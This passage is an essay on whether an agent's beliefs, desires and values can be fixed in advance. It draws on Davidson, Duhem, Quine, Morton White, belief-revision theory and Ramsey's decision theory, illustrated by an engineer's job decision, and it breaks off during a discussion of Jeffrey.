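# Holism about belief, desire and value, and whether an agent's premises can be fixed in advance

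## What it would mean to fix an agent's premises

Holism about belief, desire and value is a group of views in the philosophy of mind and the philosophy of practical reason. These views share the claim that what each belief, desire or value is, and what it leads a person to do, depends on the person's other beliefs, desires and values and on their circumstances. Some philosophers draw the stronger conclusion that nobody could write down in advance a list of beliefs, desires and values that would settle what an agent will do, or what it should do. The stronger conclusion may be true, but it does not follow from the shared claim alone.

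Philosophers use "attitude" to mean a mental state with a content, such as believing that it is raining or wanting to stay dry. Beliefs should fit the facts, so someone who finds out that it is not raining should stop believing that it is. Desires and intentions instead guide people in changing the facts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason*, a person who intends to go shopping on Wednesday does not drop the intention on noticing that she has not shopped yet; she goes shopping when Wednesday comes. A value is a view about what is worth having or doing. It is steadier than a desire, because a person can hold it even when she does not feel like acting on it.

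Practical reason is the capacity to use reflection to work out what to do. On the usual picture, this reflection starts from attitudes the agent already has, which *Practical Reasoning and Inference* calls "premise-attitudes". An agent's premise set is the set of beliefs, desires and values from which this reflection is supposed to start.

### Mara's decision

Mara, a structural engineer, has until Friday to answer a job offer from a firm in another city. Someone who knows her well might write down the following.

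- A. She wants to design bridges, and is tired of checking other engineers' drawings.
- B. She believes that the new firm would have her designing bridges within a year and that her present firm never will.
- C. She does not want to end up with less money than she has now.
- D. She believes that the new salary would leave her slightly better off, even after the higher rent.
- E. She thinks it important to see her father, who is 79 and lives near her, at least once a month.
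- F. She believes that the train back takes three hours, which makes a monthly visit easy.

So she takes the job. A and B give her a reason to go, and the other four remove the two obvious objections, money and her father.

The reasoning from A and B has the form of Aristotle's practical syllogism, which moves from something wanted and a fact about the situation to an action. The British philosopher David Wiggins (1980) says in *Weakness of Will, Commensurability, and the Objects of Deliberation and Desire* that the first premise concerns the good and the second concerns the possible. Mara acts as she does because she sees in the fact about the new firm a way of serving her wish to design bridges. The American philosopher Donald Davidson worked with a similar pair, a desire and a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives the example of a man who flips a switch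 because he wants the light on and believes that flipping the switch will turn it on.

On Wednesday her father's doctor tells Mara that her father is losing his memory and will soon need somebody with him most mornings. She still wants to design bridges, the money still works out, the train still takes three hours, and she still thinks a monthly visit important. All six items on the list are still true, but the decision no longer follows from them. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible, meaning that a new premise can undo the conclusion without any earlier premise proving false. A valid deductive proof, by contrast, stays valid whatever premises are added. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* traces the subject to Aristotle, who thought that in everyday practical matters people rely on generalisations that hold only "for the most part".

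The doctor's news is a missing fact that bears on a concern the list already touches, but the list can also leave out a concern. Suppose Mara promised an apprentice that she would see him through his exams next spring. She and whoever wrote the list have both known this all along, but it was left out because it seemed to have nothing to do with jobs. The promise became relevant when the offer arrived.

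Adding the father's illness and the promise as items G and H would not complete the list, because a cousin may then offer to move in with the father, or the apprentice may quit. Adding a last line, "and nothing else matters to this decision," would close the list. With that line and some ranking of the listed concerns, the conclusion could follow as strictly as anyone likes. But the line was false on Wednesday, and nobody could have been sure of it on Tuesday without knowing everything that might turn out to matter.

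### Predicting, advising, building

People might want Mara's premise set for different purposes, and a list good enough for one can fail for another.

Mara's sister wants to predict what Mara will do, so she has to record Mara's beliefs as they are, including the mistakes. If Mara believes that the train takes three hours when it really takes five, her sister should record three. She should also record that Mara puts off unpleasant conversations, because Mara's dread of handing in her notice may keep her where she is. People do act against their own judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who reads a mystery novel for another hour while judging that it would be better to get back to work.

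A friend advising Mara needs to use the true journey time and should not count her dread of a conversation in favour of staying. Philosophers also disagree about where the friend's premises should come from. Internalists, following Bernard Williams, hold that Mara has a reason to take the job only if taking it would advance something she is already motivated to pursue. Externalists think she can have reasons that do not depend on her prior motivations, so an externalist's list of premises for Mara may include things she has never cared about.

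Finally, someone might build an agent and write its premises for it. Because this list doesn't describe an existing mind, it can't be inaccurate in the way the sister's can, but it can still be a bad list. If a program applies a fixed rule to items A to F and returns "accept" on Tuesday, it will return "accept" on Wednesday too. The list and the rule settle what the program does but not what it should do, which is presumably what the builder cared about.

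### Three claims that share a name

Confirmation holism, which Pierre Duhem proposed for physics and W. V. Quine extended, is the view that people test statements against experience in groups and never one at a time. If Mara's train journey home lasts four and a half hours, she may conclude that item F was wrong, or she may keep her belief about the normal journey time and blame engineering works or distrust her watch. The late arrival counts against all these beliefs together, and she has to choose which one to give up. Confirmation holism does not cover what she wants or ought to do.

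Attitude holism, which Davidson defended, is the view that an agent can have an attitude, or an interpreter can credit the agent with it, only as part of a system of other attitudes. Mara could not want to design bridges if she had no beliefs about what a bridge is for. How large the system must be is a separate question. In *Is Content Holism Incoherent?*, Kirk Ludwig (1993) defines an extreme view on which the content of every thought of a given kind depends in part on the content of every other thought of that kind. On that view, two people can share a thought only if they share every thought of that kind, and Mara could not learn one new train time without losing every belief she had before. Ludwig argues that the extreme view is self-contradictory, and he doubts that anybody has seriously held it. A far milder view, which he calls molecularism and does not count as holism, is that having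 a thought requires having some related thoughts. Believing that the train takes three hours requires a few beliefs about trains and hours, and probably none about bridges. Attitude holism, as most people would understand it, does not require the extreme view.

Holism of reasons is the view that a consideration that favours an act in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another. Mara's father's illness counts against her taking the job as long as he lives near her present home. If her brother, who lives in the new city, takes him in, the same illness becomes a reason to go.

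These claims are easy to confuse, but none obviously entails another. A person could accept that evidence bears only on groups of beliefs taken together and still think that a promise always counts in favour of keeping it. Ludwig makes a related objection about theories of interpretation. Choosing between two theories of what a speaker thinks requires weighing each theory as a whole, but so does choosing between theories about anything else. He remarks that this is no more evidence that thoughts depend on one another than it is that comets do.

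### Two senses of "closed"

The word "closed" causes similar trouble. In Davidson's sense, a system is closed if strict laws stated in its own vocabulary can explain every event in it. Davidson argues in *Mental Events* (1970) that the mental is not such a system, because too much from outside affects it. For example, a fever on Thursday night might change what Mara does on Friday, though it is not a belief, a desire or a value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism*, Davidson thinks only the physical sciences offer the prospect of a closed system.

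A closed list is a set of premises that settles what the agent does or should do without anyone ever needing to add anything from outside. Wiggins discusses this kind of closure in a passage that Sophie Grace Chappell (2022) quotes at length in *Needs, Values, Truth*, a review of his essays of the same title. He writes that no theory can treat an agent's concerns as forming a "closed, complete, consistent system" if it hopes to reconstruct practical reasoning even as well as logic reconstructs deductive argument. The "system" here is the stock of concerns that a person brings to a situation, and his point does not involve strict laws.

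Either kind of closure can exist without the other. The rules of chess are a closed list for deciding whether a position is checkmate, but the players are not a closed system, since a fire alarm can end the game. A finished physics would be a closed system, but it would not give anyone a closed list of Mara's concerns. Davidson goes further and says that even if every mental event were a physical event, a person who knew the entire physical history of the world might be unable to predict or explain a single mental event, described as mental.

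The fever matters to the sister because she wants to predict what Mara will do. If her list must predict everything Mara does, without exception, a single fever is enough to make it fail. This limit on prediction is real but not very interesting here, because it would hold even if Mara's attitudes were unrelated to one another. It does not affect the friend's question about what Mara should do.

### The argument in steps

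The case against fixed premises, put as strongly and as plainly as possible, goes like this.

1. Attitudes depend on one another. What an agent believes, wants and values, and what any one of these leads it to do, depends on the rest.
2. Which attitudes bear on a decision depends on the situation, and no list made beforehand contains everything that could come to bear.
3. Deliberation can change the very ends from which it began.
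4. A fixed premise set would have to be finite, given beforehand, and sufficient to settle what the agent does or should do.
5. So there is no fixed premise set.

The steps have different sources. One formulation of step 1 is Davidson's claim that beliefs and desires lead to behaviour only by way of further beliefs, desires and other attitudes, "without limit".

John McDowell argues for step 2 in *Virtue and Reason* (1979). He imagines someone who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. Her concern for her friends and her awareness of the trouble explain the action. But they would equally explain the action of someone who stayed with the friend while thinking that she ought not to. To understand the action as an expression of how the agent thinks one should live, one also has to know why she acted on this concern rather than another. A ranking of concerns would answer that,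 but McDowell denies that anyone could lay down such a ranking in advance for every predicament. Mara is in this position on Wednesday. One sound practical syllogism supports going to the new city and another supports staying at home, and neither contains anything to show which she should act on.

Step 3 also goes back to Aristotle. In *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, Wiggins (1980) distinguishes a means to a settled end, such as a cloak for keeping warm, from a constituent of an end, which is part of what achieving the end consists in. Mara wants a good working life. Designing bridges would be part of such a life for her, not just a means to it, and while deciding about the job she may have to decide whether it is the part she most wants. Even the rule that one should take the necessary means to one's ends allows for a change of ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,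 many of its defenders read it as a demand for consistency, which a person can meet in two ways. If Mara is set on designing bridges and believes that only the new firm will let her, she can resolve to join it or give up that aim.

Step 4 is a definition, and each of its conditions rules out a trivial way of satisfying it. Without "finite", an endless list with an entry for every possible situation would qualify. Without "given beforehand", one could wait until Friday and then write down whatever premises fit what Mara did. "Sufficient" requires the premises to settle the matter without a further judgement about what counts. This excludes "Do whatever is best, all things considered", which is short, available today and never wrong, but leaves whoever applies it to judge what is best.

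It is tempting to think that step 1 gets to the conclusion unaided. If every attitude depends on the others, how could anyone pin them all down? But things can depend on one another and still be perfectly fixed. Let x be how strongly Mara wants the job and y how strongly she wants to stay near her father, on some made-up scale, and suppose that

x + y = 10
x − y = 2

Neither equation alone gives the value of x or y. Each unknown depends on the other, and changing the 2 in the second equation to a 4 changes both values. Yet the two equations, a finite set available beforehand, are sufficient to determine the only solution, x = 6 and y = 4. Davidson saw that interdependence proves little. He was arguing for a different conclusion, that no strict laws connect the mental with the physical, and he declined to rest it merely on the interdependence of thoughts, preferences and intentions, because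 "such interdependence is common to physical theory".

A third unknown would cause trouble. Suppose that the promise to the apprentice matters too, with strength z, so that the first equation becomes x + y + z = 10. Two equations no longer fix the values. A third equation would fix them again, until a fourth unknown was added. Ludwig diagnoses Davidson's "without limit" in much the same way. For any set of attitudes that might lead to an action, one can imagine an addition that would lead to a different action, and that is true of any system, mental or not, that further causes can enter. The difficulty comes from the openness of the system, which is the subject of step 2, and that step needs its own defence.

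Defeasibility does not supply that defence. Wolfgang Spohn sets out to account for the practical syllogism as defeasible reasoning, and *The Reasoning View and Defeasible Practical Reasoning* argues that the norms of practical reasoning are characteristically defeasible. Both could be right and a fixed list of premises could still be possible. A rule book can contain the rules that shops open on weekdays, that they close on public holidays, and that the second rule overrides the first. A reader who learns that Monday is a holiday withdraws the conclusion that the shops will be open, but the book has not changed. Step 2 requires that there be some exceptions that no one could have included in any rule book.

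Step 3 has a similar weakness. Suppose Mara revised her ends only by a rule, such as giving up any desire that rests on a belief she finds to be false. An author who knew the rule could put it on the list and so allow for every such revision in advance. Revisions to an agent's ends threaten a fixed premise set only if some of them follow no rule that the author could have written down first.

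## How Duhem, Quine and White argued that beliefs are tested together, 1906–1986

Quine argued that any belief could turn out to be mistaken. If he was right, anyone drawing up an agent's premise set has no beliefs that they can write down first and safely never revisit. Pierre Duhem (1861–1916), a French physicist and a historian and philosopher of science (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Pierre Duhem*), had made a narrower version of the argument, about laboratory physics, much earlier. His best-known statement of it is in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), but *Holism a century ago* (Brenner, 1990) traces it to an article he published in 1894.

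### A failed prediction in optics

Duhem begins *Physical Theory and Experiment*, from his 1906 book, by contrasting physiologists with physicists. A physiologist who believes that the front roots of the spinal nerves carry the fibres for movement can cut one and see whether part of the body loses movement but keeps feeling. While he looks, he can and should put his theory out of his mind. A physicist cannot do this, because he needs theory to set up any instrument or interpret any reading. Physiologists depend on theory in the same way when they use a thermometer, but the theory is somebody else's.

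Duhem's main example is about polarised light, in which the vibrations keep to one direction. F. E. Neumann held that this direction is parallel to what physicists call the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener set out to refute him, reasoning that if Neumann was right, a suitably polarised beam striking a glass plate at 45° would interfere with its own reflection and produce alternating dark and light bands. He ran the experiment, found no bands and concluded that Neumann was wrong.

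But Wiener could predict bands from Neumann's proposition only by also assuming much of the optics of his day, including A1 to A4 below.

- H. In polarised light, the vibration is parallel to the plane of polarisation.
- A1. Light consists of simple periodic vibrations.
- A2. These vibrations are at right angles to the ray.
- A3. The mean kinetic energy of the vibration at a point measures the intensity of the light there.
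- A4. The more the light attacks the coating of a photographic plate, the more intense the light.

Suppose for simplicity that this is the whole list, and let O be the statement that bands appear. The argument then runs:

(H and A1 and A2 and A3 and A4) → O
not O
therefore, not (H and A1 and A2 and A3 and A4)

The missing bands show that at least one of the five statements is false. They rule out only one of the 32 possible combinations of true and false, the one in which all five statements are true. Neumann's proposition is true in 15 of the remaining 31. Wiener could conclude that it was false only because he took A1 to A4 for granted, and as Duhem says, his conclusion deserves exactly as much confidence as those assumptions do.

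The mathematician Henri Poincaré did blame a different assumption. He showed that a physicist could keep Neumann's proposition by giving up A3 and measuring the intensity of light by mean potential energy instead, which makes the proposition consistent with the missing bands.

Duhem compares the physicist to a doctor, who can't dissect the patient and has to guess which organ is faulty from symptoms that affect the whole body. A watchmaker, by contrast, can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel until he finds the broken one. Physicists also can't prove a hypothesis by eliminating its rivals, as Euclid proved theorems by reducing their denials to absurdity, because no experiment eliminates any one rival for certain. Later in the book, Duhem leaves the choice of what to give up to the physicist's "good sense", which he does not reduce to rules.

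### Quine against permanent beliefs

Duhem was writing about physics. Quine, in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), makes a similar claim about all beliefs, from geography to logic. He does not mention Duhem there, and says he got the idea from Rudolf Carnap, one of the philosophers he is attacking. People often speak of a single "Duhem–Quine thesis", but the philosopher of science Gillies thinks there are two theses and suggests keeping the joint name for a combination of elements from both.

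Quine first attacks the belief that some statements are true purely because of what their words mean. Philosophers call these statements analytic and all other truths synthetic. The usual example of an analytic statement is "No bachelor is married." If it is analytic, no experience could count against it, and it would stay permanently on anyone's list of beliefs.

Quine contrasts "No bachelor is married" with "No unmarried man is married", which is true however one interprets "man" and "married". Replacing "bachelor" with its synonym turns the first sentence into the second, so he asks what makes two expressions synonyms. A dictionary doesn't, because its author reports a sameness of meaning that already exists. Quine then considers the test that two expressions are synonyms if swapping them never makes a true sentence false. This test is too weak in a language without words like "necessarily".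 If all creatures with hearts had kidneys, and vice versa, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" would pass it despite differing in meaning. Adding "necessarily" would separate them, since it is not necessary that whatever has a heart has a kidney. But Quine replies that "necessarily", in the sense required, applies only to analytic statements, so anyone who uses it has assumed the notion they were trying to explain.

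The remaining suggestion is that two statements mean the same if exactly the same experiences would count for and against them, and that an analytic statement is one that every experience confirms. This would work if each statement had confirming experiences of its own. Quine rejects that assumption, which is the second of the two dogmas he attacks, in favor of holism, the view that our statements about the external world face experience "not individually but only as a corporate body".

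H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson replied to Quine in *In Defense of a Dogma* (1956) that a notion can make sense even if one can define it only through closely related notions. They also pointed out that people can stop accepting a sentence either because they have changed their minds or because they have begun to use its words differently. The second is more likely when somebody starts saying "some bachelors are married". In that case, only the sentence is open to revision, not what it used to express. I think this is a serious objection to Quine's argument about meaning, but it would save only a few premises with little content, such as "No bachelor is married", which wouldn't help anyone decide about a job.

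Quine's picture of belief has become known as the web of belief, though in 1951 he described our beliefs as a "man-made fabric" that touches experience only along its edges. When an experience conflicts with what somebody believes, they have to change something, and because their beliefs are logically connected, one change forces others. They have a lot of choice about where to start. Quine concludes that a person can hold on to any statement if they are prepared to change enough of the others, if necessary by pleading hallucination, and that no statement is immune to revision. Even the law of excluded middle, which says that every statement is either true or false, could be revised, since physicists had considered giving it up to simplify quantum mechanics.

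Quine recognizes that in practice people are not nearly so free to choose which beliefs to revise. We can imagine an experience that would lead anyone to give up the belief that there are brick houses on Elm Street, and nobody would start by rewriting logic instead. He attributes this to a natural tendency to disturb the whole system as little as possible and a liking for simplicity. He describes the Elm Street belief as near the edge of the fabric, meaning only that people would be relatively likely to revise it if certain experiences conflicted with their beliefs.

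### Whether any belief can be saved

Quine's claim that a person can keep any statement is a good deal stronger than anything in the argument about Wiener. From the missing bands it follows that H and the auxiliary assumptions are not all true. It does not follow that some other set of assumptions, put together with H, would explain why there were no bands. Grünbaum (1960), in *The Duhemian Argument*, presses exactly this point. Let O′ be what the experimenter actually observes. The stronger claim is then that for every H and every O′ there is some replacement set of assumptions, R, such that

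(H and R) → O′

If R can be anything, this is trivial, because one can always take R to be "if H, then O′". In Wiener's case that would be the assumption that if Neumann is right there are no bands, which nobody would accept as optics. If R has to be a real alternative to the old assumptions, logic does not guarantee that one exists, and Grünbaum says that anyone who believes in one must produce it case by case. He went further and claimed that the testing of physical geometry supplies a counterexample. Millman (1990), in *Falsification and Grünbaum's Duhemian theses*, argues that the counterexample fails, but the demand for proof stands whether or not it does.

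In *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, Joy (1979) argues that this criticism of Duhem is unfair, because one can deny that an experiment can conclusively refute an isolated hypothesis without claiming that every hypothesis can be rescued. The Duhem scholar Ariew likewise thinks that some of the views critics attribute to Duhem would fit Quine better. This seems mostly right, but Duhem does claim that one of Newton's hypotheses could have been rescued. Newton had held that light consists of tiny projectiles, and his theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly in water. Duhem writes that physicists who had cared to try would "undoubtedly" have built a system of optics that kept the projectiles and agreed with Foucault. He does not say what that system would have been, whereas Poincaré had supplied the replacement assumption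 for Neumann's proposition.

Quine did write that any statement can be held true come what may, and *The Philosophical Significance of Quine's D-Thesis* defends him against Grünbaum. Quine himself was milder in a 1962 letter to Grünbaum, which Sandra Harding printed in *Can Theories Be Refuted?* (1976). He conceded that the thesis as he had used it was probably trivial. He had wanted it only to argue that a theory's empirical content cannot in general be divided up sentence by sentence, and for that purpose he did not mind if somebody saved a law by changing what its words meant. He also moderated his holism. In "Two Dogmas" (1951) he had written that the unit of empirical significance is the whole of science. In a 1980 foreword to *From a Logical Point of View*, which reprints the essay, he says that statements share their empirical content in clusters, and that in practice the cluster is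 never the whole of science.

Fairweather remarks in *Duhem-Quine Virtue Epistemology* that holism about testing is widely accepted. I think that is true of the moderate version, which is the only version that could support the case against fixed premises. Quine's two conclusions have opposite implications for that case. If any statement can be revised, no premise is guaranteed a permanent place on a list. But if any statement can be kept, whoever writes the list could make any premise permanent by adjusting everything else. Grünbaum objects to the claim that any statement can be kept, so the case against fixed premises is no weaker if he is right.

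### Choosing what to give up

Mara's late train shows the same pattern on a small scale. Suppose she believes that the trains are running normally today (p) and that if they are, today's journey takes three hours (if p then q). She therefore also believes that the journey takes three hours (q). When it takes four and a half, she has to accept not-q, so she cannot keep both p and "if p then q".

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson treated this problem mathematically in *On the Logic of Theory Change* (1985). They represent an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that contains everything its members imply. To accept not-q, the agent first shrinks K until it no longer implies q, then adds not-q and draws the consequences. The agent should give up as little as possible, so they consider the largest subsets of K that do not imply q. There are often several, so a "selection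 function" picks the best one or ones, and the agent keeps only the sentences that all the chosen subsets share.

If Mara believes only p, "if p then q", and what follows from them, there are two such subsets. One contains p without the conditional, and the other contains the conditional without p. This leaves her three options.

| What the selection function picks | What Mara believes afterwards |
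|---|---|
| The subset containing p | The trains are running normally, and a normal journey today does not take three hours. |
| The subset containing "if p then q" | The trains are not running normally. |
| Both | The journey did not take three hours. She no longer has a view on whether the trains are running normally. |

The rules of the theory permit all three. To choose between them, Mara needs further information about which beliefs matter more to her. In *Revisions of Knowledge Systems Using Epistemic Entrenchment* (1988), Gärdenfors and Makinson represent this information by ranking sentences by entrenchment, which is roughly how reluctant the agent would be to give each one up. If p is more entrenched than "if p then q", Mara gives up the conditional. The exact comparison is between "if p then q" and "p or q". She gives up the less entrenched of these, or both if they rank equally.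 If she gives up "p or q", she must also give up p, because p implies it. The theory puts some conditions on the ranking, for instance that a sentence is never more entrenched than something it implies, but someone has to supply most of the ranking.

Unlike Quine, this formal theory treats logical truths as beyond revision. But it answers a question his essay leaves unanswered, by showing that a person's beliefs can be listed even if they are all open to revision. Mara could give up any belief except a logical truth, yet two sentences, a ranking and a rule determine what she will believe after learning any new sentence in her language. Similarly, a clerk can print a country's current constitution even if parliament can amend every article, including the one on amendments.

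The 1985 theory takes Mara from one set of beliefs to another, but it has no rule for how her ranking should change. A list that covers Thursday's late train may therefore not cover Friday's. Logicians have since proposed such rules, and an author could add one to the list.

It would be more worrying if Mara had no ranking on Thursday morning. She may work out whether she trusts the timetable more than her assumption about normal running only when she is on the platform and has a reason to think about it. Duhem's appeal to good sense fits this description, and so does Quine's remark that the choice depends on a "vaguely pragmatic inclination". If people do choose this way, a ranking written down beforehand would be partly invented. But holism about testing shows only that people need some way of choosing, and a fixed ranking would be one.

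### White's moral syllogism

An agent's premises include values as well as beliefs about how things are. Morton White, for a time Quine's colleague at Harvard, thought that the argument for testing beliefs together also applied to moral beliefs. In *Toward Reunion in Philosophy* (1956) he wrote that knowledge and morals form a "seamless web", and in *What Is and What Ought to Be Done* (1981) he called his view corporatism. Pihlström (2011), in *Morton White's Philosophy of Culture*, notes that White's holism is wider than Quine's because it includes ethics, but also more limited because it requires people to test statements only in limited groups.

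*Morton White's Moral Pragmatism* (Sinclair, 2011) sets out White's main example, an argument about abortion. Its three premises, in plainer words than White's, are:

1. Nobody ought to end a human being's life.
2. The mother ended the life of the fetus she was carrying.
3. A fetus that is alive in a human womb is itself a human being.

Statements 2 and 3 imply that the mother ended a human being's life, and together with 1 they imply that she did what she ought not to have done. Suppose the mother feels no obligation to have acted otherwise, and so rejects the conclusion. White compares her to a chemist who predicts that litmus paper will look red and sees green. Like the chemist, she can restore consistency in several ways. She can give up the moral principle in 1, deny one of the factual premises, or even reject the logical law that links the premises to the conclusion. She can also decide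 that her feeling was mistaken, just as the chemist can decide that the paper only looked green.

More surprisingly, White thinks that people have a right to change their factual description of an act in response to their moral assessment of it. This is fairly plausible for premise 3, but I suspect that is because "human being" is not a purely factual term in this argument. To call the fetus a human being is to say that principle 1 protects it, and someone who is sure that nothing wrong happened has some reason to doubt that. Premise 2 is different, because the mother's lack of guilt is no evidence that she didn't take the life of the fetus. According to Pihlström, White himself thought it possible but rare for people to deny a descriptive statement to save a moral one.

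Quine did not accept the comparison with the chemist. In *On the Nature of Moral Values* (1978), he claims that ethics suffers from a "methodological infirmity" compared with science. A scientist can check a prediction against events that don't depend on what the scientist thinks. We can observe an act too, but we can judge whether it was wrong only by our own moral standards, which are what we wanted to check.

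White answered in 1986, in a volume of essays on Quine's philosophy, that ethics has an independent check, because feelings of moral obligation are part of experience too. As Sinclair explains, Quine's reply in the same volume depends on what he called observation sentences, such as "It's raining", on which all speakers of a language will agree in the same circumstances. (George (2004), in *Linguistic Practice and Its Discontents*, adds that these sentences largely escape Quine's doctrine that more than one translation of a language can be correct.) Quine asks whether "That's outrageous" could be one of them. He says it would not qualify even if everyone who saw a man beating a disabled person would agree to it on the spot, because people also apply it to many acts whose wrongness depends on background information that other witnesses may not have.

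In later writings White pointed out that Quine himself treated being an observation sentence as a matter of degree. Scientists reading an instrument may say "That's green" because they know more about wavelengths than most people do. If agreement among most speakers is enough, then "That's outrageous" may also count as an observation sentence in clear cases. Sinclair agrees with White that moral observation sentences are possible, but thinks he is wrong to base them on feelings of obligation, since those feelings depend heavily on what a person already believes. He suggests "That's bad" instead, because a child can learn much of its use from a parent's reactions at the time. Alican (2021), in *Quine on Ethics*, sides with Quine, on the grounds that an observation sentence has to command wide agreement about something everyone present can perceive, and others cannot perceive one person's feeling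 of obligation.

I think Alican is right about feelings. Sinclair's "That's bad" works better, because a community that has learned to use it the same way can find that a moral principle conflicts with what everyone says on seeing a particular act. But they are then checking the principle against their shared training, and a community with different training might get a different result. Pihlström makes the related complaint that White's own proposal leads to relativism.

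Quine and White disagree about whether ethics has an independent check, but the question about fixed premises can be addressed without settling that dispute. Quine could grant that a moral belief may conflict with two factual ones and that one of the three must then be given up. According to Sinclair, he found White's way of bringing in value judgements plausible on its own terms. If moral beliefs can be given up in this way, moral premises are no more permanent than factual ones, but they are also no harder to list. Whoever writes Mara's list would have to record how firmly she holds that a monthly visit to her father is enough, compared with how firmly she believes that he can manage alone. That would be tedious, and Mara might not know the answer, but White's argument does not show that there isn't one.

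Pihlström raises a problem that revising beliefs may not solve. Sometimes a person has two obligations and cannot meet both. Mara owes it to her apprentice to be there next spring, and if her brother moves her father to another city, she may also owe it to her father to be with him. She might decide that one of the obligations was never real, which White's method allows. But she could also reasonably conclude that both are real, and then she would still have to decide where to live without having a false belief to remove.

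White's extension covers moral beliefs, which Mara can accept or reject, but not everything else on her list. Her wish to design bridges is not a statement, and no observation could show it to be false. She could be wrong about whether she has the wish, or she could lose it, but neither would involve testing the wish against experience together with her beliefs about trains.

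## Why choices do not reveal beliefs and desires separately, 1926–1974

Whoever writes Mara's list has to find out what she believes and wants, and how strongly. Her sister might try to do this by watching what Mara does. That would be easy if each belief and each desire led to its own kind of behaviour, because the sister could fill in the list one line at a time.

In the mid-twentieth century Gilbert Ryle and other philosophers treated beliefs as dispositions to behave. On a simple version of this view, to believe that it is about to rain is to be disposed to take an umbrella, bring in the washing and so on. Roderick Chisholm, in *Perceiving*, and Peter Geach, in *Mental Acts*, both objected in 1957 that no particular behaviour can be predicted from a belief without assuming something about what the person wants. Geach's example was Samuel Johnson, who stood bareheaded in Uttoxeter market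 place as a penance. If Johnson stood there waiting for a shower to start, he was behaving like someone who expected rain and wanted to get wet. But nobody could have recognised that he expected rain without knowing about the penance.

The same difficulty affects definitions of desire. Someone who wants to stay dry will leave the umbrella at home if she thinks the sky will stay clear or the umbrella leaks. Defining either belief or desire in terms of behaviour therefore requires mentioning the other.

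Pettit (1998), in *Practical Belief and Philosophical Theory*, defines believing something as being disposed to act in ways that, other things being equal, would best satisfy one's desires if it were true. He also describes a refinement, due to Robert Stalnaker, that defines all of a person's beliefs at once and so no longer needs "other things being equal", but it still refers to desires. This is no fault in Pettit's account, because he is not trying to do without desires, but it would defeat any attempt to define belief without them. Davidson remarks in *The Material Mind* that defining psychological terms away no longer seems very plausible.

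Mara's sister can manage without definitions if she has enough evidence. Suppose Mara takes an umbrella on Friday, and carrying it is a loss of 1 to her on some scale of how much things matter to her. She may think there is a 0.2 chance of rain and that getting wet would be a loss of 10. Leaving the umbrella behind would then mean an average loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is more than 1. Or she may think the chance is 0.5 and that getting wet would be a loss of only 4, which also makes 2. Offering her heavier umbrellas would not show which explanation is right, since on either one she would carry an umbrella if the loss from carrying it were 1.9 and leave it if the loss were 2.1. These choices reveal only the chance of rain multiplied by the loss from getting wet, not either number.

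### Ramsey's gambles

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, had already found a way to measure both strength of belief and strength of desire in "Truth and Probability", which he wrote in 1926. He offered the agent gambles, starting with a pair so alike that the strength of the agent's desires did not affect the choice between them.

He first needs a proposition that the agent does not care about in itself, which he calls ethically neutral. Let N be the proposition that a certain coin lands heads, and suppose that it makes no difference to Mara whether it does, apart from anything she might win. Suppose also that she would rather have a concert ticket than nothing. The experimenter offers her a choice between the ticket if N is true and nothing otherwise, and the ticket if N is false and nothing otherwise. If she is indifferent, and p is her probability for N, then

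p·u(ticket) + (1 − p)·u(nothing) = p·u(nothing) + (1 − p)·u(ticket)

where u stands for utility, the strength of her preference for each prize. This rearranges to

(2p − 1)(u(ticket) − u(nothing)) = 0

She prefers the ticket to nothing, so the second bracket is not zero, and p must be one half. The experimenter has found one of her probabilities without knowing how much she wants the ticket. N has to be neutral because if she liked to see heads for its own sake, that pleasure would also have entered the sum.

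The experimenter can now use N to build a scale of utility. Two points on it are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, so let nothing be 0 and the ticket 10. If Mara is indifferent between a book for certain and the gamble that pays the ticket if N is true and nothing otherwise, the book is worth 5. More generally, if she is indifferent between a gamble on N with prizes w and z and another with prizes x and y, then

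u(w) + u(z) = u(x) + u(y)

so the gap between w and x is equal to the gap between y and z. By finding equal gaps, the experimenter can place other prizes on the scale. Suppose that a pen comes out at 2.

Once the scale is set, the experimenter can measure the probability Mara assigns to any other event. Mara chooses between the pen for certain and a gamble that pays the ticket if it rains on Friday and nothing if it does not. If she is indifferent, 10 times her probability of rain equals 2, so the probability is 0.2. If she had been indifferent between that gamble and the book, the probability would have been 0.5. Her sister can work out how much Mara minds the rain once she knows Mara's probability and knows that Mara would put up with a nuisance of up to 2 to avoid getting wet.

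Lee (2010), in *Reclaiming Davidson's Methodological Rationalism as Galilean Idealization in Psychology*, describes Davidson's version of this method and stresses how much it assumes. The agent must choose the option with the highest expected utility, and her utilities and probabilities must stay the same from one gamble to the next. Her preferences must also be transitive (if she prefers a to b and b to c, she prefers a to c), because otherwise no scale can be built from them.

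A prize must also be worth the same to her whatever the gamble is about. Suppose the concert is outdoors, so the ticket is worth only 5 to Mara if it rains. If she is indifferent between the pen and the gamble on rain, her probability of rain must be 2/5, or 0.4. An experimenter who assumed the ticket was still worth 10 would report 0.2. Leonard Savage's later decision theory also depends on this kind of assumption.

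According to Mongin (2018), Davidson thought that decision theory can separate desire from belief empirically no better than everyday psychology can. Mongin disagrees, arguing that the theory escapes some of everyday psychology's limitations. Ramsey's method supports Mongin up to a point. Offering Mara a pen gives information that her taking the umbrella does not, and someone explaining why she took it would not ordinarily think of making the offer. But the offer separates her belief from her desire only on the assumption that the ticket keeps its value in the rain, which is itself an assumption about her desires.

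### Preferences without gambles

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey objected to the gambles themselves. To consider a gamble in which a coin toss decides whether there is a war, an agent has to imagine that the toss could start one. An agent who believed that would no longer have the beliefs about war that the experimenter set out to measure.

Jeffrey's theory uses only the agent's preferences among propositions, which one can think of as a ranking of how welcome it would be to learn that each is true. Every proposition X has a probability, P(X), and a desirability, D(X). If X and Y cannot both be true, the desirability of "X or Y" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by how likely each is:

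D(X or Y) = (P(X)D(X) + P(Y)D(Y)) / (P(X) + P(Y))

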